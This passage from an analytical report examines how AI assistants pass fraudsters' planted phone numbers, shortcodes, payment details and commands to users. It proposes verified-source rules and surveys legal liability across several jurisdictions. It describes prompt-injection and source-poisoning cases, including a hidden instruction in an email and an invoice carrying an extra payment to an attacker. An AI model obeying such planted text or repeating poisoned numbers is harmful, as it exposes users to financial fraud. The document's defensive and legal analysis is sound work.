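The vendor could instead enforce the fixed rule proposed earlier, under which the assistant presents a phone number as an organisation's own only if the organisation publishes it, in this case on a verified website. The rule could work as follows:

1. The model identifies the organisation the user means and writes a placeholder where the number should go.
2. Ordinary software looks up the organisation in a register of websites whose owners the vendor has verified.
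3. The software takes the number from the contact page of that site and puts it in the answer.
4. If the page has no number, the software shows a link to the site instead.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar use of placeholders, which they credit to Simon Willison. In their version, the model that controls an agent's tools never sees an email address taken from an untrusted document. It handles only a placeholder, and ordinary software fills in the address at the end. In the phone number rule, the placeholder would prevent the model from copying a fraudster's digits, but the software would also have to remove any other number the model wrote, including one spelled out in words or broken up with emojis, as in the Dark Sourcery campaign.

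In the example, the rule would stop all 5,000 planted numbers, provided that none of them was on an organisation's own contact page. It might also reject many good numbers. In Seer Interactive's test, 36% of the numbers were missing from the companies' customer service pages. If good numbers were missing at that rate, the rule would reject about 358,000 of them. Most of the affected users would still get a number, because the software could substitute the one on the page. Only users asking about an organisation that publishes no number would get just a link.

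The rule would also have stopped the Gemini demonstration, because the number in the false security alert was not on Google's website. But a summary of a friend's email would still need to include the friend's number. The software could allow this if the answer said the number came from the sender, and it could treat any number without a named owner as unverified.

**Hacked sites.** A fraudster who hacks an airline's website and changes its contact page will defeat the rule. That is much harder than planting airline numbers on university and government sites, as fraudsters did in the recorded cases. The rule would ignore those pages because a university is not an authority on an airline's number. The vendor would have to exclude comments and uploaded documents even on an organisation's own site, or someone could post a false university helpline on the university's forum.

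Many small businesses have no website. The vendor might accept a verified map listing instead, but *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?* (Williams, 2026) reports that scammers are adding AI-generated images with false phone numbers to business listings. An assistant that can read images might take the number from the picture. To prevent this, the software would have to use only the field that the owner controls, so it would have no number to give for a plumber who has never claimed their listing.

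**Disputed ownership.** Two firms may share a name, or former partners may both claim a business. A company may also let its web address lapse, and a fraudster can then buy it. The vendor would need a way to settle disputes and regular rechecks of its register. It could withhold the number during a dispute.

The rule also doesn't cover honesty. A fraudster can set up a "flight assistance" company and publish his own number on its website, where it is correctly listed as his. The rule would stop the assistant from presenting that number as Emirates', but not from recommending his company.

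Despite these failures, the rule could meet the four conditions for a security boundary. An investigator could check a case against the register and a saved copy of the contact page, and the vendor would have to promise to repair violations. If the assistant took a number from a university's site, that would be a bug in the assistant, whereas a hacked airline site would be a breach of the airline's security.

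The vendor could limit the promise to organisations in its register and extend it over time. Lasker, Simon and Haziz found 374 targeted brands, few enough for a small team to verify by hand. Starting with the banks and airlines that fraudsters most like to impersonate would be reasonable, even if it took years to cover small businesses such as plumbers.

### Shortcodes, payment details and commands

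Paid shortcodes suit a fixed rule at least as well as phone numbers do. To bill for a text, a network needs a record of its price and whom to pay. With access to those records, the assistant's maker could apply a rule that shows the owner and price with any advice to text a shortcode, and withholds the advice if it can't find them. In the parcel example, the user would see that the text costs money and that the parcel company doesn't own the number. An investigator could check what was shown against the network's records, so a vendor could promise this protection.

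The rule would need separate records for each country, because the same digits may belong to different services in different countries. It would not cover fraud that runs up charges through texts to ordinary foreign numbers. It also would not stop a fraudster who rented a shortcode under a plausible name, though the price would still be visible.

Bank details are harder to verify because a business may print its account number only on invoices, not on any public page. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues) describes an agent that has to pay a bill using a document that contains both the real account number and an instruction to send an extra "service fee" to the attacker's account. Both payments use the same tool and draw on the same document, so knowing which document a number came from isn't enough to tell the real payment from the attacker's.

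Their system records in advance where each detail of a payment should come from. If the user typed the amount, or the account number belongs in a particular field, ordinary software can compare the values. If the number is in free text, the system refers the payment to a language model, which helps decide whether to approve it, block it or ask the user. On a benchmark of attacks disguised as part of the task, 5.94% succeeded. However, the system checks only actions the agent is about to take, so it does not check an assistant's advice to the user about which account to pay.

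An assistant's vendor could promise that the assistant will present account details as a known supplier's only if they match details already confirmed for that supplier. This boundary would be checkable and would catch an invoice with a changed account number. A new supplier's first invoice has no earlier details to match, so the assistant could only say who sent the details and suggest confirming them through another channel.

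For common software, the assistant could copy the installation command exactly from the maker's verified documentation, just as it would copy an airline's phone number. This would have helped with the fake DeepSeek page, because that page would not have been in the register.

Many users, though, want a command or code for their own problem, and no official page contains it. Luo and colleagues cite a developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after using code from ChatGPT's search feature. The code sent him to a fake service for the cryptocurrency Solana, where he gave away his private key. A rule limiting where code may connect could have caught this, but it would need a list of genuine services.

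Xiang and colleagues doubt that better models alone can settle such cases. A coding agent may read advice to install a package that seems relevant but is malicious, and people often follow online troubleshooting instructions without checking them either. In their view, some of these decisions need human judgement or a policy set by the user's organisation. Filters also work poorly here, because many legitimate Linux commands begin with "sudo", which Li, Yu and colleagues give as an example of a word that triggers wrongful refusals. When an assistant writes a command for a particular request, the vendor can reduce the risk, perhaps by testing the command on an isolated machine first, but it can't promise much more than that.

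### Controls outside the assistant

Like the assistant's maker, the universities and governments whose sites carried false numbers can interrupt the fraud, by stopping strangers from publishing there. Blocking these pages is more effective than deleting them later because, as Globes reported, assistants continue to use archived copies of deleted pages.

A phone company can make all those copies harmless at once by disconnecting the number. All 154 of the fake airline addresses that Alice Woodard found used the same number. The fraudster can get a new one, but then he has to plant it everywhere again and wait for assistants to find it. The phone company would need good evidence before it cut off a customer, and it may be in a different country from the victims. Paid shortcodes are simpler to deal with because the phone company collects the money, so it can hold the payment for a few weeks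 and return it if people complain.

Banks and card companies can act later still, and their checks work equally well whether the bad advice came from an assistant, an email or a stranger on the phone. In the case Couch-Friedman described, American Express stopped the $4,500 charge because the transaction looked suspicious. A bank can also compare the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account, which would expose a fraudster who gave a company's name with his own account number. These checks don't help if the victim pays a real company that overcharges, as some of the false airline agents did.

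Impersonated firms can do more than most of those contacted for Dark Sourcery were willing to accept. They can ask the main assistants for their own phone number every day and report false answers. They can also publish the correct number prominently and in a form that software can read. Otherwise, an assistant following the verified-number rule would have no number to show. Hannon searched for a number only after failing to reach the airline, so an airline that answered its phone would leave fewer customers exposed to fraudsters.

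## Who bears the loss in law

A bounty programme's rules set out what a company will pay researchers to report. They don't bind a court, and a user who loses money never agreed to them. Google can decline a report of a false airline number as out of scope and still be liable to a traveller who loses money by ringing it. A vendor can also rate a flaw critical and fix it before anyone exploits it, in which case nobody has a loss to claim for.

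Courts have decided few cases about what AI assistants tell people. The best-known decisions concern an airline's mistake about its own fares and false accusations against businesses, so they don't clearly apply when an assistant gives someone a fraudster's phone number.

### An airline's own chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. According to the law firm Lerners, Moffatt did not open the link. Air Canada later refused him the reduction.

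In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars.

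The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked. In Business Law Today's summary, a company can't expect a customer to compare one part of its website with another.

The maker of a general assistant that repeats a fraudster's number is in a different position from Air Canada, which was describing its own fares to its own customer, knew the right answer, and kept the money its mistake had cost him. OpenAI doesn't sell Emirates tickets or run the Emirates call centre, and the traveller's money goes to a criminal. The reasoning about checking is also weaker here. Moffatt would have compared two statements by the same company, whereas a user who looks up the number on the airline's website is consulting someone who knows better than the assistant's maker. In any case, the decision doesn't bind other courts.

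Moffatt's claim does show that a company can be liable for an answer without any breach of its security. Nobody had attacked the chatbot.

### Whose statement an AI summary is

A Munich court dealt more directly with AI search in 2026. Two publishing companies sued Google because an AI Overview had linked them to fraudulent schemes. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* traces the case to a search on 20 January for one company's name and the German word for a fraud scheme. The connections did not exist, according to ASIS International, and Google did not correct the text after the publishers sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

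A search engine that lists other people's pages has some protection against such claims. The court held that the AI Overview was different because it consisted of Google's own statements. It ordered Google to stop, with a possible fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal, so the ruling may not stand.

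Google also argued that users could open the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI* quotes the court's answer that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not "regularly exempt from liability for this statement". The court thus rejected much the same argument that Google made to Consumer NZ about links.

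The Munich claimants were the businesses that Google's summary had described falsely, and they got an order for Google to stop. A deceived traveller would seek compensation for relying on a summary, which is a different claim with different requirements. The ruling may be more useful to an airline, because Emirates would have a better chance of obtaining an order against Google if a court treated "this is the Emirates reservations number" as Google's own statement. But the Munich summary contained accusations that were not in its sources, whereas a planted number does appear on the fraudster's page.

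### Section 230

That difference matters even more in the United States because of Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. It provides that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. The service has no such protection for content it creates, even in part.

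Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) places AI Overviews in a longer dispute over whether platforms act as publishers. Early platforms mostly relayed posts in date order, but later ones chose what to show each user, which looked more like publishing. An AI summary goes further because the company's software writes the sentences. In *Defamation by chatbot*, Baughman argues that Section 230 doesn't protect such text. She cites a pending case in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over a claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The commentary on the Munich ruling likewise concludes that American law could make Google liable for its AI's output where it would not be liable for search results.

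Both arguments are strongest when the model made up the false statement. The company has a better defence when the model repeats a phone number that a fraudster planted. In a 2008 case against Roommates.com, a federal appeals court asked whether the service had "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. In the airline answers, the fraudster supplied the harmful part, which is the number.

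An older case about fake locksmiths also helps the company. Genuine locksmiths complained that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were showing customers fraudulent competitors who posed as local businesses. The search engines had also turned vague locations on the fraudsters' websites into exact points on a map. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Section 230 protected the search engines, because using a neutral algorithm to convert someone else's information into another form did not make it theirs. A company could argue that its AI assistant does the same when it turns a web page into a sentence.

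The traveller's best reply is that the assistant did more than convert the page's content. If the page listed a number and the assistant added that it was official, the company wrote the words that removed her doubt. If the page already called the number official, that reply fails. This is awkward for victims, because a company may have more protection when a criminal planted the number than when the model invented it, although the planted number is far more dangerous.

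Hidden instructions raise the same issue. In the Gemini email demonstration, the attacker wrote the whole false warning, so Google could call it another person's content. A claimant would have to argue that Google's product was at fault for how it presented the warning, or for failing to separate the email from instructions.

Claims about design have had some success. Jones (2026), in *Jury Verdicts Against Meta, Google Tee up Fight Over Tech Liability Shield*, reports that juries in California and New Mexico awarded over $381 million in cases about harm to children. The claimants avoided Section 230 by targeting how the platforms were built instead of what users had posted. Someone who lost money to a false airline number could similarly argue that the assistant should have shown where the number came from. But such a claim is much harder to make for lost money than for psychological harm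 to a child.

*Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports Google's most recent American court victory over its AI Overviews, in which a federal judge ruled against the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske. The ruling doesn't help settle who bears the loss from attacker-controlled advice, because the companies brought antitrust claims about lost web traffic.

### Negligence and disclaimers

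Even if Section 230 did not bar the claim, the user would still have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her loss.

American courts have been reluctant to impose a duty on publishers to check the accuracy of what they publish. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous one and needed liver transplants. The court held that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate. In 2011, a Utah court applied similar reasoning to software, in a suit against Google by a pedestrian who followed its walking directions onto a busy road and was hit by a car. Courts are usually less willing to compensate purely financial loss in negligence than physical injuries like these, though they make an exception for some careless misstatements in the course of business.

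A fraudster's crime does not necessarily relieve a company of responsibility. A company can be negligent for exposing people to a crime it should have foreseen, and Google and OpenAI can hardly call this fraud unforeseeable after the reports of 2025 and 2026. But foreseeability alone is not enough to make a company liable. A company that answers a billion people can foresee almost every kind of mistake, and courts worry about creating a duty with no natural limit.

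A traditional test for reasonable care is Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L). Suppose an assistant will give one false number to 1,000 more people and 1% of them will lose $4,000 each. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $4,000, or $40,000. Building a verified register of every business would cost far more, although it would also stop many other false numbers. Blocking the one number would cost very little, but the company has to know about it first.

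Disclaimers can defeat a legal claim in two ways. The company's terms of use may limit what it owes, or a warning may make it unreasonable to believe the assistant's answer. The second argument succeeded in Georgia in 2025, in a suit the radio host Mark Walters had brought against OpenAI because ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT warned of errors and the journalist had not believed the accusation.

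A traveller who dials the number has believed it, so her case differs on that point. But a claim for misrepresentation usually requires reasonable reliance, and OpenAI would argue that a user who had read its warnings should have checked. The studies described earlier suggest that such warnings have little effect on what people do. A court can accept that evidence and still decide that a reasonable person would have looked at the airline's website. The Munich court rejected the same defence, but the claimants in that case were not the people who had read the warning.

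### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without requiring the injured person to prove carelessness, and it expressly covers software and AI systems. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective.

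The Directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the traveller who sends money to a false airline has no claim under it, and neither does the person who texts a paid shortcode. Someone who follows a planted command that wipes her family photographs might have one.

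Even she would face an objection, because the Directive counts software as a product but not information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar distinction under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

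The difference between source poisoning and indirect prompt injection could decide a claim under the Directive, if it covers the type of harm. An assistant that repeats a false page (source poisoning) looks rather like the newspaper, while one that follows a third party's hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection) looks more like faulty software, because the problem is in how the program handles its input.

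### The new European payment rules

Payment law gives some victims a quicker remedy than suing an assistant's maker. EU law currently treats payments differently depending on whether the customer authorised them. If a thief uses a customer's login details, the payment is unauthorised and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) describes a ruling of 15 October about a Polish customer who entered her details on a fake bank site and lost about €700. Her bank had to refund her even if it thought she had been grossly negligent, but it could then try to recover the money by proving gross negligence. A customer who is tricked into making the transfer herself generally has no right to a refund.

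A new Payment Services Regulation would partly change this. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the member states' governments approved it by 27 votes to none on 29 October. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) adds that a committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December and that the final vote is listed for 14 December. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before autumn 2028.

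The final text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, recognises that a deceived customer may have agreed on "manipulated premises affecting the integrity of the consent". This resembles the earlier objection to treating the user's decision as free. But the text rejects a general right to refunds as too expensive for banks and likely to make customers less careful. A consumer gets a full refund only when the fraudster pretends to be her own bank and uses "communication channels attributed to" that bank. She must also tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police, and she loses the refund if the bank proves she was grossly negligent.

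Someone who pays a fake airline gets nothing under that rule. It is less clear whether the rule protects someone who asks an assistant for her bank's helpline and gets a fraudster's number. The text plainly covers a caller who fakes the bank's real number, and it covers copies of the bank's website or app. It doesn't specify whether a number that never belonged to the bank becomes a channel "attributed to" it when an assistant presents it as the bank's. Read literally, the phrase could include such a number.

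The regulation also makes some online companies pay. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough* summarises the rule as making platforms liable to banks if they learn of fraudulent content and fail to remove it. The final text is narrower than that summary suggests and requires all of the following:

1. The bank has refunded the customer, either for an unauthorised payment or for impersonation of the bank.
2. Illegal content that a hosting provider stored gave rise to the payment.
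3. The provider has lost its protection under the EU's Digital Services Act, typically because it knew of the content and did not act quickly.

The provider then compensates the bank. The customer has no claim against it under this rule.

An assistant may escape the second requirement. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) calls this a first for an AI chatbot. Lawyers had disagreed about whether a service that composes answers could count as a search engine, and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that it should. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance.

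If ChatGPT were classed as a very large search engine, the payment rules would require OpenAI to alert users to new kinds of scam, tell them how to report fraud and set up a channel for exchanging information with banks. But the duty to compensate banks applies to hosting, which means storing material that a user has supplied. The university whose website carries the false number, or the company that runs its servers, fits that description better than OpenAI does.

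If an assistant's answer is the company's own statement, as in the Munich ruling, the company isn't protected by the rules for hosts of other people's content. For the same reason, it may not count as a host that has to compensate the bank.

### Three ways of dividing scam losses

Britain, Singapore and Australia have each adopted rules on who repays scam victims. The British scheme is the simplest, and the most generous to victims who send the money themselves.

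| | Who pays | Limit | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement | The sending and receiving payment firms, half each | £85,000 per claim | Not covered |
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | The bank if it failed in its duties; otherwise the phone company if it failed in its own; otherwise the customer | No fixed limit | Not covered |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Any regulated business whose breach contributed to the loss | No fixed sum for each scam | Not named among the first sectors |

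Before October 2024, British customers tricked into sending money depended largely on voluntary refunds. The Supreme Court had held in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023) that a bank owes a customer no duty to question her clear instruction. Under the present scheme, payment firms must normally refund these transfers within five business days if they were made between British accounts. Firms can deduct up to £100, except from vulnerable customers, and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. The scheme does not cover transfers abroad or card payments.

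Payment firms thus pay for frauds that begin on other companies' services. Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025) cites 2024 press reports that the government planned to make technology companies contribute, but found no progress by December 2025. The payments regulator had instead proposed publishing data on the firms that victims named most often.

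Singapore's framework, which began in December 2024, covers a much smaller group of frauds. It applies only when a fraudster tricks the customer into entering her credentials on something like a fake website and then uses them without her permission. The bank's duties include sending immediate alerts and delaying risky actions on a newly activated security token. Phone companies must block certain text messages. If both have done what the framework requires, the customer bears the loss. The framework does not cover a customer who is deceived into making the transfer herself.

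Australia's scams framework, passed in 2025, requires regulated businesses to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. Under it, scammed customers can claim compensation only if a business breached those duties. They claim first from the business and then through an external complaints body. The duties apply only to sectors the government has designated, and it chose to begin with banks, phone companies and some digital platforms, including social media and paid search advertising. That list covers a fraudster's advertisement but not an unpaid sentence in an AI summary, so the government would probably have to extend it to cover AI summaries.

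### A £3,000 transfer

Suppose a user asks an assistant for an airline's phone number and gets a fraudster's. The fraudster tells her that her booking has failed and that she must pay £3,000 by bank transfer to keep her seats. She pays but gets no seats.

If both accounts are in Britain, she should get back at least £2,900 unless the bank can show gross negligence. If the bank deducts the full £100, the two payment firms each pay £1,450. She doesn't have to prove that the assistant gave her the number, which helps considerably if she has deleted the conversation. The assistant's maker pays nothing under the scheme.

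She could sue the company for the remaining £100, but few people would. If the refund failed and she sued for the full £3,000, she would need to show that the company had taken on responsibility for the accuracy of its answer. In the leading English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the House of Lords accepted that a careless statement could create liability for financial loss. The bank that made the statement still won, because it had disclaimed responsibility. A court today would also consider whether such a disclaimer was fair to a consumer.

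In the EU, she would probably bear the loss of an equivalent sum herself. She authorised the payment, and the new regulation would not change the outcome, because the fraudster pretended to be an airline, not her bank. She might still recover the money if her bank had not checked the account holder's name as required. Under the new regulation, the bank would also have to refund her if it couldn't prove that both banks had monitored the transfer for signs of fraud.

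If the caller instead gets her login details and makes the transfer himself, the payment is unauthorised, even though the lie and the phone number are the same. Today the bank must refund her first and argue about gross negligence afterwards, as the October ruling confirmed. The new regulation would be less favourable to her on this point, because a bank with good reason to suspect gross negligence could take 15 business days to investigate before deciding whether to refund her.

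In Singapore she has no claim under the framework because she sent the money. In Australia she would have to identify a regulated business that had failed in its duties, most plausibly her own bank if it ignored signs of fraud. In the United States, federal protection for electronic transfers mainly covers unauthorised ones, so she would have to rely on her bank's goodwill or sue.

### A warning a month earlier

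Suppose someone had reported that number to the assistant's maker a month before her call, with a saved answer and a link to the airline's real contact page, and the company had done nothing.

The British refund stays the same. The payment firms still bear nearly all of the loss, and the scheme gives them no claim against the company that ignored the warning. She has little reason to sue once she has her money back. As a result, that company has the least financial reason to prevent the loss, even though it could have done so most easily.

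In the EU, a warning is central to the rule on platforms because a host that knows of illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. The Digital Services Act requires a notice precise enough for a careful company to see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice that identifies the number and includes the airline's own list should meet that standard, but a general complaint that assistants repeat scams would not. The new payment rule still would not help in the airline case, because the customer's bank has refunded nothing and so has nothing to recover from the platform. The warning would matter under that rule if the caller had used her login details and the company that received the warning counted as a host. Otherwise, she would have to rely on the warning in an ordinary claim under national law.

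The effect in the United States depends almost entirely on Section 230. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone posted offensive advertisements under Kenneth Zeran's phone number, and he received a flood of angry calls. He complained to the company repeatedly, but the court held that Section 230 protected it even after it knew about the posts, because liability on notice would push services to remove anything anyone complained about. If the law covers an assistant's answer, the month's warning may therefore have no legal effect. If it doesn't, the warning could be her best evidence. She could use it to answer the objection that the company couldn't check every number, since the company only had to block one.

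The warning makes no difference under Singapore's framework, which gives assistants no duties. Australia's framework requires regulated platforms to act on what they learn about scams, so the warning would be strong evidence against one of them. It would have little effect on a company outside the designated sectors.

A report to a bounty programme can serve as this kind of warning even when the company rejects it. Google and OpenAI both rejected documented cases from the Dark Sourcery researchers. If those reports named particular numbers, and a user later lost money by calling one, her lawyer could use the closed reports to show what the company knew and when. Google's "out of scope" response explains not paying the researcher, but not why the number was still appearing a month later. OpenAI's "not reproducible" is a somewhat better defence because it implies that the company at least tried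 to reproduce the answer.
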